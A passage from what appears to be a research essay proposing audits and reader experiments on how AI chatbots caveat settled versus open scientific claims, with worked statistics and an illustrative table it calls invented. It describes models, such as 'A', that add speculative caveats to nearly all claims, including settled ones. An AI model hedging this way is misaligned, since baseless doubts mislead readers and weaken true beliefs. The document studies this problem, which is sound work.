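B scores far higher than A on the difference between the share of open claims a model caveats and the share of settled claims it caveats. A caveats almost all claims of both kinds, so readers can learn very little from its caveats about which claims are in doubt. A would rank first on a test of open claims alone, because it caveats five more of them than B does. The difference is zero for a model that caveats every claim and for one that never uses a caveat.

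A's small difference could even be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval is

$$0.70-0.60\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30}{100}+\frac{0.60\times0.40}{100}}\approx 0.10\pm0.13$$

so the true figure could be anywhere from −3 to 23 points. For B, the interval is 46 to 68 points. With 100 claims of each kind, an audit can easily tell these two models apart, but it couldn't reliably separate B from a model with a difference of 50 points.

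The labels could still change how A and B compare. If six of B's eight caveats on settled claims are like the sentence about coastlines, only two are speculative, and B is even better than it looks. But if only 20 of B's 65 caveats on open claims identify what is in dispute, while 50 of A's 70 do, then A explains open questions better, even though it too often adds speculative caveats to settled claims. A single score would hide this difference, so the auditors should separately report how often a model adds a speculative caveat to a settled claim, how often it identifies what is unresolved about an open one, and how many of the limits on the specialists' list it includes.

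### The same explanation with different endings

An audit can show that a caveat is baseless, but only readers can show whether it does any harm. The most direct experiment would take one AI-written explanation of a settled finding and change only the last sentence. For the tides, the versions could be:

- no added sentence
- a neutral fact, such as the distance to the Moon
- the grounded caveat about the shape of the coastline
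- the speculative caveat about current theory

The neutral fact is there because any extra sentence lengthens the explanation and may distract from the main point. All readers would know that a chatbot wrote the text. Each would read about several subjects, so that the results don't depend only on explanations of the tides.

In earlier experiments, Warren and colleagues tested baseless doubts in chatbot answers, Zhou and colleagues tested how misplaced hedges affect later reliance, and Bott and colleagues added caveats to news reports. Neither these experiments nor the vaccine-statement study compared a grounded caveat with a speculative one on the same AI explanation.

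The first two outcomes to measure are comprehension and belief. Participants could rate from 0% to 100% how likely it is that the Moon is the main cause of the tides (true) and that beaches an hour apart always have high tides of about the same height (false). The averages in the table are invented. For simplicity, each group's error is the mean squared gap between its average answers and the truth, as if the group were one reader.

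| Last sentence | Moon is the main cause | Beaches always have similar tides | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 0.185 |
| Grounded caveat | 90% | 25% | 0.036 |
| Speculative caveat | 80% | 60% | 0.200 |

In this example, the grounded caveat corrected a mistake, while the speculative one weakened a true belief. If the real results showed no difference between the effects of the speculative caveat and the neutral fact, that would be good evidence that people ignore speculative caveats, at least the first time they see one.

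Measuring later reliance requires a decision with something at stake. Participants could answer new questions on the same subject for a small payment, choosing each time whether to use the chatbot's answer or spend some of the payment to look it up. Participants who have become more careful in a useful way will look up more of the doubtful answers, while those who have only lost confidence will look up more answers whether or not they are doubtful.

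Testing whether people learn to ignore real warnings takes longer. One group would first read 20 explanations with speculative caveats, and a second group would read 20 without them. Both groups would then read about an imaginary drug, including a sentence near the end saying that people with kidney disease clear it slowly. They would then decide whether a patient with kidney disease should take the drug without asking a doctor. If the first group misses the warning more often, they have learned from the earlier caveats to skip such sentences. A third group could first read 20 explanations with grounded caveats, to check whether people simply tire of caveats of any kind.

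The researchers should also ask participants about the main claims again a week later, because people may remember a doubt and forget how weak it was. They would then have to tell them which caveats were baseless, and preferably check that the correction worked.

A few hundred people per group would be enough to detect moderate effects. If answers about the Moon have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 5-point drop in belief with 80% power would take about 250 people in each of two groups. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share who heed the kidney warning, with the same power, would take about 290 per group. A 2-point drop in belief would take about 1,600 per group to detect. Half a sentence of doubt may have an effect that small, and a study with 250 people per group would probably miss it.
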